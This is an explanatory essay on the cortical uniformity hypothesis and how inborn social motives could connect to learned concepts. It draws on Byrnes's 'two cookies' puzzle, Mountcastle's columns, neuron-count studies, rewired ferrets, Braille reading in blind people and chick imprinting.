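# Cortical uniformity and the origin of inborn social motives

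## The learning cortex, the inborn circuits and the puzzle of how they connect

Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every part of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the human brain, runs the same general learning algorithm. An area for vision and an area for speech would then differ mainly in their connections. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed the hypothesis in the 1970s, and researchers still disagree about it. It matters for psychology because people everywhere seem to want status, feel guilt when they have wronged someone, and love particular people. If these motives are inborn, genes must build them somewhere, and general-purpose learning tissue seems a poor place for them. The older, smaller structures below the cortex are the obvious alternative, but they have no access to the concepts, such as friend, insult and promise, that the motives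 seem to be about.

### The parts of the brain

The neocortex ("the cortex" for short) is a few millimetres thick and has six layers in most places. Vision, hearing, planned movement, language and most of a person's knowledge of the world depend on it. The striatum, a mass of cells beneath the cortex, receives signals from nearly all of it and helps select which action to carry out. The amygdala is an almond-shaped cluster of cells deep in each temporal lobe. Textbooks associate it mainly with learning what to fear.

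The hypothalamus, a small group of cell clusters at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps the heart and lungs going and has sensory and motor circuits of its own. One is the superior colliculus, a visual centre near the top of the brainstem that turns the eyes towards sudden movement. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to another that makes the animal run, so they can do this without the cortex.

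Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, sorts parts of the brain by whether they must learn before they are useful. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), he puts the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum (at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement) in a "learning subsystem". The cortex, defined broadly to include the hippocampus, and the striatum together make up about 80 percent of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum adds roughly another 10 percent. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the rest, which he calls the "steering subsystem" and which works from birth.

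This division is a hypothesis, and Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists would accept it. It allows the steering subsystem to change with experience, but only in very limited ways. Byrnes cites a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that strengthens as the mouse wins fights, making it more aggressive. The circuit in effect keeps a count of wins, and it could not come to represent something like cookies.

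### Two ways of learning

A learning algorithm is a fixed procedure for changing a system in response to what happens to it, so that it does better later. A phone's keyboard runs one. When the phone is new, the keyboard doesn't suggest its owner's nickname for her sister, but it starts to after she has typed the name a few times. It learned the nickname from her typing, using a procedure the manufacturer built in. In brains, learning probably works mostly by changing the strength of connections between neurons.

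In supervised learning, a learner improves by checking each guess against the right answer. Someone buying avocados squeezes one, guesses that it is ripe, and finds out by cutting it open at home. After a few dozen avocados, they can judge ripeness fairly well by squeezing. On a widely held view, much of the cortex's work is predicting what the senses will deliver next, and the sensation that follows serves as the correction. A cortex could build a detailed model of the world this way without a teacher to label anything.

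Reinforcement learning needs less guidance, because the learner gets only a reward, a signal of how well things have gone, without being shown the right action. For example, a dog that begs at every chair round the dinner table but receives scraps only at grandfather's soon goes straight to his. The scraps are the reward, and the behaviour that came before them becomes more frequent.

Both kinds of learning need a signal from outside the learning procedure that marks something as the right answer or as a reward. Scraps reward the dog because dogs have inborn circuits that respond to food. The signal can also come from a comparison inside the animal. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises its own thousands of times. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, dopamine neurons (cells that carry reward signals) respond to whether a note came closer to the memorised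 song or strayed further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. So the brain can compute a reward from something quite elaborate, and can switch the computation on and off.

### What uniformity claims, and what it allows

Cortical uniformity holds that all parts of the neocortex run the same general learning algorithm and differ only in their settings and connections. The settings include how fast an area learns, how long it stays open to change in childhood, and how thick its layers are. The connections follow a coarse inborn wiring plan, which routes signals from the eyes to one region and from the ears to another, and links regions to each other in a far from random way. No one of note claims that all areas are literally identical. Byrnes, who feels strongly that the hypothesis is basically right, expects that a future scientist with a nuts-and-bolts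 understanding of one cortical area would be well on the way to understanding any other. The hypothesis would be wrong if some area contained, say, a ready-made procedure for grammar or guilt that no change of settings or inputs could turn to another use.

Byrnes also points to anatomy. The six-layered cortex blends gradually into an older three-layered kind, and he doubts that two unrelated algorithms could blend this way and remain useful at every step. However, the tissue's appearance is only indirect evidence of what it computes.

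Cortical uniformity is distinct from the claim that the cortex *learns from scratch*, meaning that its outputs are of no use to the animal until experience has shaped them. As Byrnes notes, a cortex with fifty thousand different learning algorithms in fifty thousand patches would not be uniform, but it could still learn from scratch. He thinks uniformity gives good reason to believe in learning from scratch, because if one algorithm ends up doing both vision and language, the difference must have come from what it learned. But the puzzle about social motives arises from learning from scratch, so people who doubt uniformity still face it if they accept that the cortex has to learn what a friend or a promise is.

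Both claims allow for inborn biases. Genes still supply the learning rule, the rule for turning what the cortex has learned into output, the wiring plan and the settings. These make some patterns much easier to learn than others. A learner needs such biases because any finite experience is compatible with infinitely many conclusions, and without biases it would have no reason to prefer one of them. But uniformity requires the cortex's own biases to be general enough to serve vision, speech and planning alike. That allows a bias towards patterns that are coherent in space and time, but rules out inborn knowledge of when to feel guilty.

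Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean "unlearned". He observes that even empiricists, the traditional opponents of innate ideas, who hold that knowledge comes from experience, readily accept inborn learning mechanisms, since nobody can learn how to learn starting from nothing. The dispute is over how many such mechanisms there are and how specialised they are. "Massive modularity", at one extreme, is the view that the mind consists of many task-specific systems, each with its own evolutionary history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* lists Carruthers among its supporters, along with the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Clark Barrett. Cortical uniformity is the opposite view, but it applies only to the cortex, so it is compatible with any amount of specialised machinery below it.

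### Why some values must be inborn

Some such inborn machinery must exist, and the best argument for it comes from proponents of massive modularity. *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2005) starts from David Hume's point that no statement about how things are entails how they ought to be. One animal may treat a human infant as something to care for, another as prey, and a parasite as a home. All of them may have good information about the infant, but its value is not in that information, so no general-purpose procedure for finding patterns can extract it. Each animal's brain must add the value, and since learned values have to start from something, an irreducible core of values must be inborn.

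A defender of cortical uniformity can accept all of this and locate the core in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Hume's point on its own shows only that the core cannot be empty. The argument does not settle how large the core is, as Tooby and colleagues acknowledge. Their own list is long, and includes a preference for sweet tastes over putrid ones, but also for social approval over disapproval and for a faithful mate over an unfaithful one.

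People can acquire new values that feel basic. Carruthers describes children who learn to eat broccoli, which is bitter, because it comes dipped in sugar or peanut butter. After a while they enjoy it plain, for its own sake. The wish for status may be learned in the same way, since admired people get food, help and mates, and a general learner might come to love the admiration itself. Or the wish may be inborn, like the liking for sweetness. How strongly or sincerely people feel it can't show which is true, because the children sincerely like broccoli too.

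### Two cookies

If at least some social motives are inborn and rooted below the cortex, it is hard to explain how they connect to learned thoughts, as Byrnes showed in 2019. Imagine a child who thinks "Alice got two cookies and I only got one!" and is indignant. In her cortex, the thought is a pattern of firing neurons that could be labelled pattern 7,482,943. The label is arbitrary because the pattern formed during her own life, and the same thought will involve different neurons in her brother's cortex. The circuits that could produce indignation lie elsewhere. (Byrnes first placed them in the amygdala and later corrected this to the hypothalamus and brainstem.) Those circuits contain no information about cookies or Alice. The cortex represents both but has no inborn idea of unfairness, so something must connect its learned pattern to the circuits that produce indignation.

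Genes cannot simply wire the thought of unfairness to the inborn circuits, because no gene can specify in advance which neurons will come to represent that thought. Saying that the brain learns the connection does not help much, because learning needs a right answer or a reward. Here the right answer would be a signal that fires when something unfair has happened, and a circuit that could generate that signal would already have solved the problem.

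Sweetness and the diving bird do not raise this difficulty. The tongue has receptors for sugar, and genes can lay down the path of the nerves from them. The bird's outline is simple enough for an inborn visual circuit to detect. Unfairness has no receptor or outline. The child may see Alice's plate, hear about it from her brother, or work it out the next morning from the crumbs, and she will be indignant in each case. Byrnes offered a tentative answer in the same year, based on the way people model each other's feelings. Five years later he was still working on the general problem. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) compares a person's whole understanding of the world to a vast number of unlabelled entries of the form "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", some of which must nevertheless set off inborn social reactions.

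He calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who had a somewhat different worry. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, discussed the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret such symbols as being about horses or the weather, but Harnad asked how the symbols could mean anything to the system itself. He compared the system's situation to trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unexplained words.

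Harnad's proposed solution was to tie the elementary symbols to the senses. A system would have detectors for the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything else, and the symbol "horse" would name whatever set off those detectors. The system could then define further symbols by combining the first ones in strings such as "an X is a Y that is Z". He allowed that some detectors might be innate, but thought most must be learned, since evolution could hardly have produced detectors for every category a person would need.

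By Harnad's standard the child's concept of a cookie is in good order. It grew out of seeing and tasting cookies. The difficulty is that a *second* system, the one below the cortex, has to respond to the concept without having taken part in any of that learning, and for that system the cortex's signals really are like entries in a foreign dictionary. Sensory grounding in the cortex therefore leaves the puzzle standing. (The borrowed name is also a little loose, because Harnad denied that neural networks are symbol systems in the strict sense.)

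### What an explanation has to deliver

An explanation of an inborn social motive needs a trigger that genes can specify, such as a sound, a touch, a crude shape or a state of the body. A circuit below the cortex must be able to detect this trigger without learned concepts. The explanation also needs a route from the trigger to learned concepts, so that years later just thinking of a snub can hurt. Finally, the resulting motive must fit how people behave.

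The last demand has more bite than it may seem to. Tooby and colleagues break it into four tests, which they aimed at general-purpose learners but which any account ought to pass:

- It should produce the abilities and motives that people do have.
- It should not produce ones that they lack. Children in American cities, they note, rarely develop fears of cars and stoves, which do injure them, and often fear snakes and the dark.
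- It should not depend on information that the environment does not contain, such as a signal of what is objectively worth wanting.
- It should yield the observed mixture of sameness and variety across people and cultures.

Attachment is hard to explain because it fixes on an individual. Genes cannot encode a particular mother's face, and whatever crude cue starts the process will fit many other women equally well. Yet the child's love does not transfer to the next person who matches the cue.

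Status raises the opposite difficulty because there is no limit to what can mark it. Cattle confer it in one society and academic citations in another. In the Asterisk essay's example, someone feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, although no inborn circuit could represent "scientist". An account of this shame also has to explain why the scientist's opinion hurts when a stranger's might not.

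Guilt may have no sensory trigger. Someone can lie awake in a dark, silent room feeling guilty about a lie that nobody will ever discover. Only a thought sets off the feeling, so the learned concept must be able to activate the inborn circuit without input from the eyes or ears. The resulting feeling must also differ from fear of punishment, because people can feel guilty even when they are sure they have got away with it.

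## Mountcastle's proposal and the rewiring experiments, 1957 to 2023

In 1957 Mountcastle published recordings from single neurons in the part of the cat's cortex that handles touch. He lowered a fine electrode into the cortex of an anaesthetised cat and looked for the stimulus that made each neuron fire. Some neurons responded when he bent a hair, others only when he pressed harder or moved a joint. When the electrode went in at right angles to the surface, nearly all the neurons it passed responded to the same kind of stimulus on roughly the same patch of the body. The kind of stimulus changed from one stretch of the path to the next if the electrode went in at a slant. Mountcastle concluded that this area consists of narrow vertical columns running through all six layers, and that the neurons in a column work together.

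A few years later David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found columns in the cat's visual cortex. The neurons in each column respond most strongly to edges tilted at the same angle. By 1978 physiologists had found columns in every area where they had looked. That year Mountcastle published a long essay in *The Mindful Brain*, a book he shared with the biologist Gerald Edelman, and proposed that the whole neocortex consists of this one kind of unit, repeated.

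### From similar structure to similar operation

The essay's inference has three steps:

1. All areas of the neocortex have the same layers, the same main types of cell and the same plan of internal connections.
2. Tissue with the same structure performs the same operation.
3. Areas plainly do different jobs, so the difference must come from their connections, meaning where their signals come from and where their output goes.

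The conclusion is that the cortex is uniform, with the column as its repeating unit. The Google researchers Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012) write in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* that the larger columns contain about 60,000 cells each and that most connections reach no further than a couple of millimetres.

Cortical areas look somewhat different under a microscope, and anatomists have used these differences to map the cortex for more than a century. In the engineer Jeff Hawkins's retelling, quoted in the forum essay *How uniform is the neocortex?*, Mountcastle's explanation was that regions look slightly different because of what they are connected to. This is plausible, but it makes the first step hard to refute, since a defender can attribute any visible difference to the connections.

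The second step, from similar structure to a similar operation, is the weakest. What a patch of cortex computes depends on how strong its connections are and on the rule by which they change, and the stains of the 1970s showed neither. Two areas could contain the same cells in the same layers and still learn by different rules. Similar structure makes a similar operation more likely, because evolution would have less reason to keep the structure constant if the operations had diverged, but it doesn't prove that the operations are similar.

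Mountcastle later allowed for more variety. A chapter in *The Human Brain Evolving* quotes him as writing in 2003 that inputs are "convolved with different intrinsic operations in different cortical areas". Taken literally, this contradicts the strictest form of the hypothesis. It is still compatible with the looser form that Byrnes defends, because the different operations could be one algorithm with different settings.

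### How many neurons lie under a patch of cortex

The first step of the inference was at least open to counting. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, counted every neuron in a strip of tissue 30 micrometres wide and 25 micrometres thick, from the outer surface down to the white matter (the bundled fibres beneath the cortex). They chose 30 micrometres partly because it is about the width of the narrowest columns. They did this in six areas of the brains of mice, rats, cats, macaque monkeys and two young men who had died in accidents. Their averages for four of the five species, rounded, were:

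| | Motor | Touch | Frontal | Temporal | Parietal | Primary visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109 | 112 | 111 | 111 | 105 | 112 |
| Cat | 104 | 107 | 108 | 114 | 111 | 110 |
| Macaque | 110 | 109 | 112 | 110 | 115 | 268 |
| Human | 102 | 104 | 103 | 108 | 104 | 259 |

Apart from one column, the counts in the table are strikingly similar. Human cortex is up to three times as thick as a mouse's, but the same number of neurons lie under each patch of surface, only further apart. Rockel and colleagues also cited evidence that the two main classes of cell occur in similar proportions in different areas. They explained the visible differences between areas by their connections, much as Mountcastle had. The thalamus, in the middle of the brain, relays nearly all sensory signals to the cortex. Areas that receive heavy input from it have middle layers dense with small cells, while areas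 that exchange most of their signals with other parts of the cortex have a thicker third layer with larger cells.

The exception is the primary visual cortex of primates, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, which has about two and a half times as many neurons per strip as anywhere else. The reason may involve combining signals from both eyes. In tree shrews, the part of the visual cortex that does this had 193 neurons per strip, while the part that serves one eye had the usual 110. Rockel and colleagues thought other specialised areas might also have extra neurons, such as Broca's area, which is important for speech, or the auditory cortex of bats. They still suggested that the form of processing might be essentially similar everywhere, but called the link between their strips and working columns conjectural.

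A strip of that size covers 750 square micrometres of surface, so 110 neurons in it amount to about 147,000 per square millimetre. In *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008) tested this figure on nine primate species and a tree shrew and found that the number varied threefold between species. *The elephant brain in numbers*, a later paper from the same research group, gives averages of about 123,000 for the squirrel monkey, 80,000 for the human and 10,752 for the elephant.

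The numbers also vary within a single brain. Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, reported a pronounced front-to-back gradient across the cortex in seven primate species. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, found three- to fourfold variation along the right cortex of one 65-year-old woman.

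In *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* (2013), Carlo and Stevens repeated the 1980 experiment with modern methods and confirmed its result. They used stereology, a set of sampling rules for estimating the number of objects in a solid from thin slices without counting any object twice or favouring large ones.

These results seem to contradict each other, but the studies measured slightly different things. Ribeiro and colleagues cut their hemisphere into 101 slices with an industrial deli slicer, separated the grey matter from the white with a scalpel, and broke the tissue down into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei. They stained the nuclei, counted a sample under a microscope, and used an antibody to find what fraction belonged to neurons. This method covers the whole cortex but averages over each slice, which includes several areas. Rockel's method samples only a well-chosen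 spot in a known area.

The two techniques give similar totals for the same chimpanzee visual cortex, so the counting method is probably not the main reason the results differ. The choice of areas and species matters more. Carlo and Stevens followed the original design of five areas and five species, which could not show how elephants differ or whether there is a front-to-back gradient. Shrinkage may also explain some of the gap in the absolute figures. Rockel and colleagues found that human tissue shrank by 18 percent in each direction during preparation. Correcting for that would lower 147,000 to roughly 99,000 per square millimetre, not very far from the later human average.

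The constant therefore holds for many ordinary areas in a few familiar mammals, but it is not a general law of the cortex. This matters less to the question of a shared algorithm than the heated dispute suggests. A learning procedure that works with 110 neurons per strip could presumably work with 80 or 270, with the number as one of its parameters. Even if the numbers were equal, that would not show that all areas use the same procedure.

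The shapes of the cells bear a little more directly on whether the cortex is uniform. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* (2022), certain neurons in macaques and marmosets have small, simple branches in the primary visual cortex and progressively larger and more complex ones in areas further forward. A neuron with more branches can combine more signals, but anatomy alone can't show whether this is only a difference of degree or whether the forward areas compute something else.

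### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

A more direct test is to change an area's inputs and see how it develops. If areas differ because of their connections, auditory cortex that receives signals from the eyes during development should become something like visual cortex. Ferrets are convenient for this test because they are born so immature that the fibres from their eyes are still growing towards their targets.

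Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported the first such experiment in 1988. In newborn ferrets, they destroyed the tissue that the optic fibres would normally reach and cut the pathway that brings sound to the auditory part of the thalamus. Some of the optic fibres then grew into the auditory thalamus, which was still connected to the auditory cortex, so the cortex received visual signals through its usual input pathway. Once the ferrets were grown, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to light, and some responded most strongly to edges at a particular tilt or movement in a particular direction, as neurons in visual cortex do. Christine Métin and Douglas Frost obtained related results in 1989 by routing visual signals to the touch cortex in hamsters.

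Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur then studied how these neurons were arranged. In a ferret's normal visual cortex, neighbouring neurons prefer similar tilts, and the preferred tilt rotates around certain points like the blades of a pinwheel. In 2000 the team reported pinwheels in the rewired auditory cortex too. The connections between distant neurons within the area had also become patchy, like those in visual cortex. But the map was less orderly than a normal one, and Dean and colleagues mention that some of the tissue's original bias towards hearing may have remained.

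Neurons can respond to light without the animal seeing anything. Also in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether rewired ferrets could see, using animals rewired in one hemisphere only. The ferrets learned to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During training, the lights appeared only on the side that the normal hemisphere served. When the experimenters then showed lights on the side that only the rewired hemisphere served, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for lights. The ferrets no longer did so after the experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

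The ferrets' sight through the rewired hemisphere was coarser than normal, and they needed wider stripes to tell a striped pattern from a plain one. The auditory cortex may not be the cause, because the optic fibres that reach the auditory thalamus come mainly from a class of retinal cells with slow, weak responses. The cortex was therefore working from poorer signals than visual cortex normally gets, and these experiments don't show how well it would have done with better ones.

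One can accept all of this evidence and still reject a shared algorithm. Every cell in the body carries the same genes, yet stem cells turn into liver or muscle depending on where they are. *How uniform is the neocortex?* raises the possibility that cortex works similarly, with every area containing the same set of preset programmes, such as one for visual input and another for auditory input, and incoming signals triggering the matching one. The rewired auditory cortex would then have switched on the programme for vision, which would produce the same experimental results as a shared algorithm.

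The essay's author once thought an account like this was the most likely. He changed his mind largely because artificial neural networks trained by one general method had become good at tasks as different as recognising images and playing Go. Their success shows that a general learner can handle such different tasks, which had been an open question, but it is much weaker evidence about how a ferret's brain does so. A better test of preset programmes would be a kind of input for which evolution could not have prepared one, and the closest case is a blind person reading Braille.

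### Transplanted cortex, and what sets the borders

Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted cortical tissue instead of rerouting fibres. The touch cortex of a rat contains *barrels*, clusters of cells visible under a microscope, one for each large whisker on the opposite side of the face. Visual cortex has nothing like them. In 1991 they reported transplanting pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos late in gestation into newborn rats, at the place where the barrels form. Fibres carrying whisker signals grew in from the thalamus, and barrels developed in the transplanted tissue.

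The visual tissue could still form barrels, a structure normally found in the cortex for touch. The experiment examined anatomy, though, and did not test what the new barrels could compute. Fibres from the thalamus arrive already sorted into clusters, one per whisker, so the input may partly determine the barrel pattern. Older tissue might not have formed barrels.

The transplants were part of a dispute about how the cortex comes to be divided into areas. Pasko Rakic proposed in 1988 that the embryo contains a *protomap*. The cells that will produce the cortex line the fluid-filled cavities of the embryonic brain, and he argued that they already differ according to the area they will supply. Their daughter cells migrate straight outwards, carrying the map into the cortex. Rakic thought this map was incomplete and that incoming fibres help set the final size of an area. O'Leary argued in 1989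 for a *protocortex*, a sheet that starts out much the same everywhere and acquires its areas mainly from the fibres that grow into it.

Experiments on mice soon gave Rakic's side considerable support. Mice without the gene *Gbx2* have a damaged thalamus, and hardly any of its fibres reach the cortex. Emily Miyashita-Lin and colleagues found in 1999 that regional differences in gene activity still appeared in the cortex of these mice. O'Leary's own laboratory reported in 2000 that mice without the gene *Emx2* have shrunken visual areas and enlarged frontal ones. A signalling protein called FGF8 normally spreads through the embryonic cortex from the front. In 2001, Tomomi Fukuchi-Shimogori and Elizabeth Grove added a second source near the back, and some mice grew a second, partial set of barrels.

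Most researchers now accept some mixture, in which genes lay down a rough map and incoming fibres sharpen the borders and shape much of what lies inside them. The cell counts also suggest a mixture. Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that a single rule relating grey matter volume to the number of neurons throughout the cortex would fit a protocortex, while a separate rule for each area would fit a protomap. They found two rules, one for the back of the brain and one for everything else. The prefrontal cortex, at the very front, which people often treat as the most distinctively human part, followed the same rule as its neighbours.

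Cortical uniformity is compatible with either theory. Rakic and O'Leary disagreed about what fixes the position of an area, and genes could mark that position from the start simply so that the right fibres find it. The *Emx2* mice would then show that genes can shift the boundary between two areas, which reveals little about how the cortex within each area works. But a protomap removes one argument for uniformity. If patches of cortex differ in their active genes before any signal reaches them, some of those genes could in principle affect how the patch learns. Whether they do is a question for the later studies of gene expression.

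### Visual cortex in people born blind

Researchers could not ethically deprive a person's visual cortex of its usual input, but they can study people born blind, whose visual cortex stays active without it. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported from brain scans that the primary visual cortex of people who had been blind from early life became active when they read Braille.

Activity on a scan may contribute nothing to reading, so Leonardo Cohen and colleagues (1997) tested whether reading Braille depended on it. They used brief magnetic pulses to disrupt the cortex at the back of the head. Blind readers made more mistakes with Braille, and some felt that dots were missing or that there were extra ones. Sighted people identifying raised letters by touch were not affected in the same way. In another case, a skilled Braille reader who had been blind from birth had a stroke that damaged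 her visual cortex on both sides. She could still feel that there were dots on the page, but she could no longer read them.

Braille is less than two centuries old, so no gene can hold a programme for it. A weaker form of the stem-cell objection is still possible, because an inborn programme for fine spatial patterns might handle dots under a finger as well as dots on a retina. Language responses in the visual cortex are harder to explain this way. In 2004 Amir Amedi and colleagues showed that magnetic pulses over the back of the head make blind people worse at coming up with a verb to go with a noun, a task that does not seem to need any spatial skill. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words.

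Nobody has shown that a blind person's visual cortex does everything a language area does, though. The usual language areas are intact and active in blind people, and the visual cortex may make only a fairly modest contribution.

### Against reorganisation

In 2023 Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, published the article *Against Cortical Reorganisation*. They re-examined ten classic studies that seemed to show parts of the brain taking over new functions. *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves* (2023), a notice from Makin's institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, summarises their argument that brains adapt by using latent capacities present since birth, not by giving new functions to previously unrelated areas.

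One of their examples begins in the 1980s, when Michael Merzenich and colleagues found that after a monkey lost a finger, the patch of touch cortex that had served it came to respond to the neighbouring fingers, as if they had taken it over. Makin's group later numbed people's index fingers with an injection and examined the same part of the human cortex. They found that the index finger's patch had carried information about the other fingers all along. The apparent takeover could therefore have come from strengthening signals that were already present.

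This account probably covers a good deal of the evidence from blindness. Even in sighted people, the visual cortex has indirect connections with areas for touch, hearing and language. Blindness could strengthen these connections without anything having to grow in an unexpected direction. The account also weakens the evidence from another popular case, mentioned in *How uniform is the neocortex?*, of a man who had the left half of his brain removed when he was five and grew up to have above-average intelligence and a steady job. The right half of the brain has much the same set of areas as the left, and in a small child it already takes some part in language. His recovery therefore shows at most that an area can take over from its mirror image, not that visual cortex and language cortex are interchangeable.

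The ferrets are harder to explain this way. Their optic fibres did reach a new destination, and an auditory cortex does not ordinarily contain a faint map of edges that could be strengthened. From birth, the ferrets' auditory cortex must have had the capacity to form such a map if it received the right input.

Makin and Krakauer's argument about latent capacities leaves open what those capacities are. Cortical uniformity offers one possible answer, that every area has the same very general capacity to find patterns in whatever signals reach it. The rival answer is that each area has its own special operation, such as comparing positions, and will apply it to signals from any sense. Both predict that a blind person's visual cortex will help with Braille. The findings on grammar and verbs favour the general capacity, but only somewhat, because researchers still argue about what the visual cortex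 contributes to those tasks.

Makin and Krakauer's criticism counts mainly against the idea that any area of the adult brain can take on any function. Cortical uniformity doesn't require this, because a general learner may lose most of its flexibility after early learning, as happens when people try to learn the sounds of a second language later in life.

### Several algorithms with the same result

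The rewired ferrets show that the auditory area's procedure is not limited to sound. They are much less informative about whether the auditory and visual areas share one procedure, because different procedures can produce similar results. In computer simulations, Andrew Saxe and colleagues (2011), whose work Dean and colleagues describe, compared several learning algorithms with considerably different mathematics. Given sensory data, all of them learned similar features, and none was clearly better than the rest as a model of the cortex.

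Almost any reasonable learner that receives images should therefore develop neurons that prefer tilted edges. The experiments on rewired ferrets might have given much the same results even if the auditory and visual cortex used different algorithms of this kind. To tell the algorithms apart, an experimenter would have to find an input that they handle differently, or watch connections change in both areas and work out the rule. Saxe and colleagues claimed only that "qualitatively similar" learning occurs throughout the *primary sensory* areas, and Dean and colleagues point out that this is weaker than the general hypothesis.

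The experiments in ferrets and hamsters changed the input only to primary sensory areas, which receive their signals almost directly from the senses. This limits what the experiments show about guilt and friendship, which also depend on other areas. Planning and much of social judgement depend on the prefrontal cortex, which gets most of its input from other parts of the brain and has no obvious set of input fibres that a surgeon could swap. Defenders and critics of uniformity disagree mainly about whether such areas need their own algorithm.

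The experiments do give firmer support to learning from scratch, at least for the features that sensory areas detect. The ferrets' auditory cortex could not have contained a ready-made map of visual edges where one later formed, and that map was useful to the animal. The rest of the brain also could not have been set up in advance to treat activity in auditory cortex as light. But the ferrets went to the spout for lights they saw through the rewired hemisphere, even though in training they had seen lights only through the other one. Other parts of the brain must have learned during the animal's life to treat those signals as visual.

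This is a small instance of the problem of the two cookies, in which one part of the brain has to make sense of patterns that formed in another. The ferrets' brains solved it, probably using other areas of cortex and the striatum, which can themselves learn and had months of lights and sounds to learn from. An inborn circuit in the hypothalamus can learn far less, and the ferret experiments provide no evidence of how it could come to respond to a learned pattern.

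## Imprinting, newborn faces and play without a cortex, 1935 to 2017

In 1935 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz published a study of how birds come to treat other animals as companions. He had hatched greylag geese in an incubator, and he was the first large moving thing they saw. The goslings followed him as they would normally have followed their mother. Lorenz called this *Prägung*, or "imprinting" in English. He made the behaviour famous, though Douglas Spalding had described it in chicks in 1873.

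A gosling's urge to follow must be inborn, because it appears before following has brought any reward, but the gosling has to learn which goose to follow.

Lorenz believed that imprinting could happen only in a short period early in life and that nothing could undo it, so he didn't count it as ordinary learning. Later research has supported his claim about the early period better than his claim that imprinting is permanent. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026), a review of the research on chicks, describes an experiment in which chicks imprinted on one object and spent time with a different one the next day, which weakened their preference for the first.

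### Two systems in the chick

Much of the evidence about how imprinting works comes from a group at Cambridge led by Gabriel Horn. In their standard experiment, a chick hatches in the dark and then spends up to an hour or two in a running wheel, facing either a rotating red box lit from inside or a rotating blue cylinder. Later the experimenters offer it both objects and measure what percentage of its approach is toward the familiar one, so a score of 50 means no preference. Fifteen minutes of exposure can create a preference that lasts at least two days.

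Horn's group traced the memory to a small region of the forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). Chicks did not imprint if the experimenters had removed the IMM on both sides before training, although their behaviour seemed otherwise normal. In another experiment, the group stimulated each chick's IMM with trains of electrical pulses at one of two rates for a total of five hours. When the chicks later saw flashing lights, they approached the one flashing at the rate of their own stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas instead had no such effect. So a pattern can become attractive to a chick without coming through its eyes, as long as it reaches the IMM.

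The group found a second system when they replaced one of the artificial objects with a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. Removing the IMM abolished the preference for a familiar box but largely spared the preference for the fowl. In the 1980s, Horn, Johan Bolhuis and Mark Johnson showed that chicks need no experience of the fowl to prefer it. Chicks that had only run in the wheel in darkness preferred the fowl a day later, while chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator did not. McCabe suggests that in nature the mild stress of being alone may switch the preference on.

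This inborn preference is crude. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* reports that chicks chose a whole stuffed fowl over a box covered with scrambled pieces of one, but they also approached a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, a predator. The experimenters concluded that the chicks were responding to the arrangement of the head and neck. Much of their evidence was indirect, according to *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (2019). For example, chicks showed no preference between a whole hen and a hen's head mounted on a box, which could also mean that the test was too insensitive to find a difference. Researchers have since found other inborn preferences, and *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024) lists red colouring and self-propelled movement among them.

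The IMM allows a chick to recognise an individual. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, normal chicks can tell it from another with similar plumage, but chicks without an IMM cannot. The nerve poison DSP4 also impairs imprinting but does not affect the inborn preference. Horn's group therefore proposed that an inborn detector turns the chick towards anything roughly hen-like, and a separate system then learns the details of whichever hen is there. Byrnes later drew on this two-process theory to defend cortical uniformity.

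Researchers know much less about where the inborn detector is. Byrnes, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised March 2025), suggests the optic tectum, the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus, but says he hasn't read the literature deeply. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports a study that found no difference in tectum activity between chicks that preferred the fowl and chicks that did not. According to *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* (2020), a part of the bird's brain comparable to the mammalian amygdala does respond selectively to hens, though it could be receiving the detector's output.

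Birds also have no six-layered neocortex, and the IMM does work that the cortex might do in a mammal. These experiments therefore show how an inborn detector can guide a learner, but they do not test whether the mammalian cortex is uniform.

### What the time window does

The inborn detector would accept many hens, and imprinting on a red box shows that the learning system will accept things that are nothing like a hen. In the wild, the mother is almost always the first conspicuous moving thing a young bird meets, so timing can identify her without the bird's genes specifying what she looks like. Similarly, a new employee who is told that their manager is whoever lets them in on the first morning can reliably identify the manager without a description.

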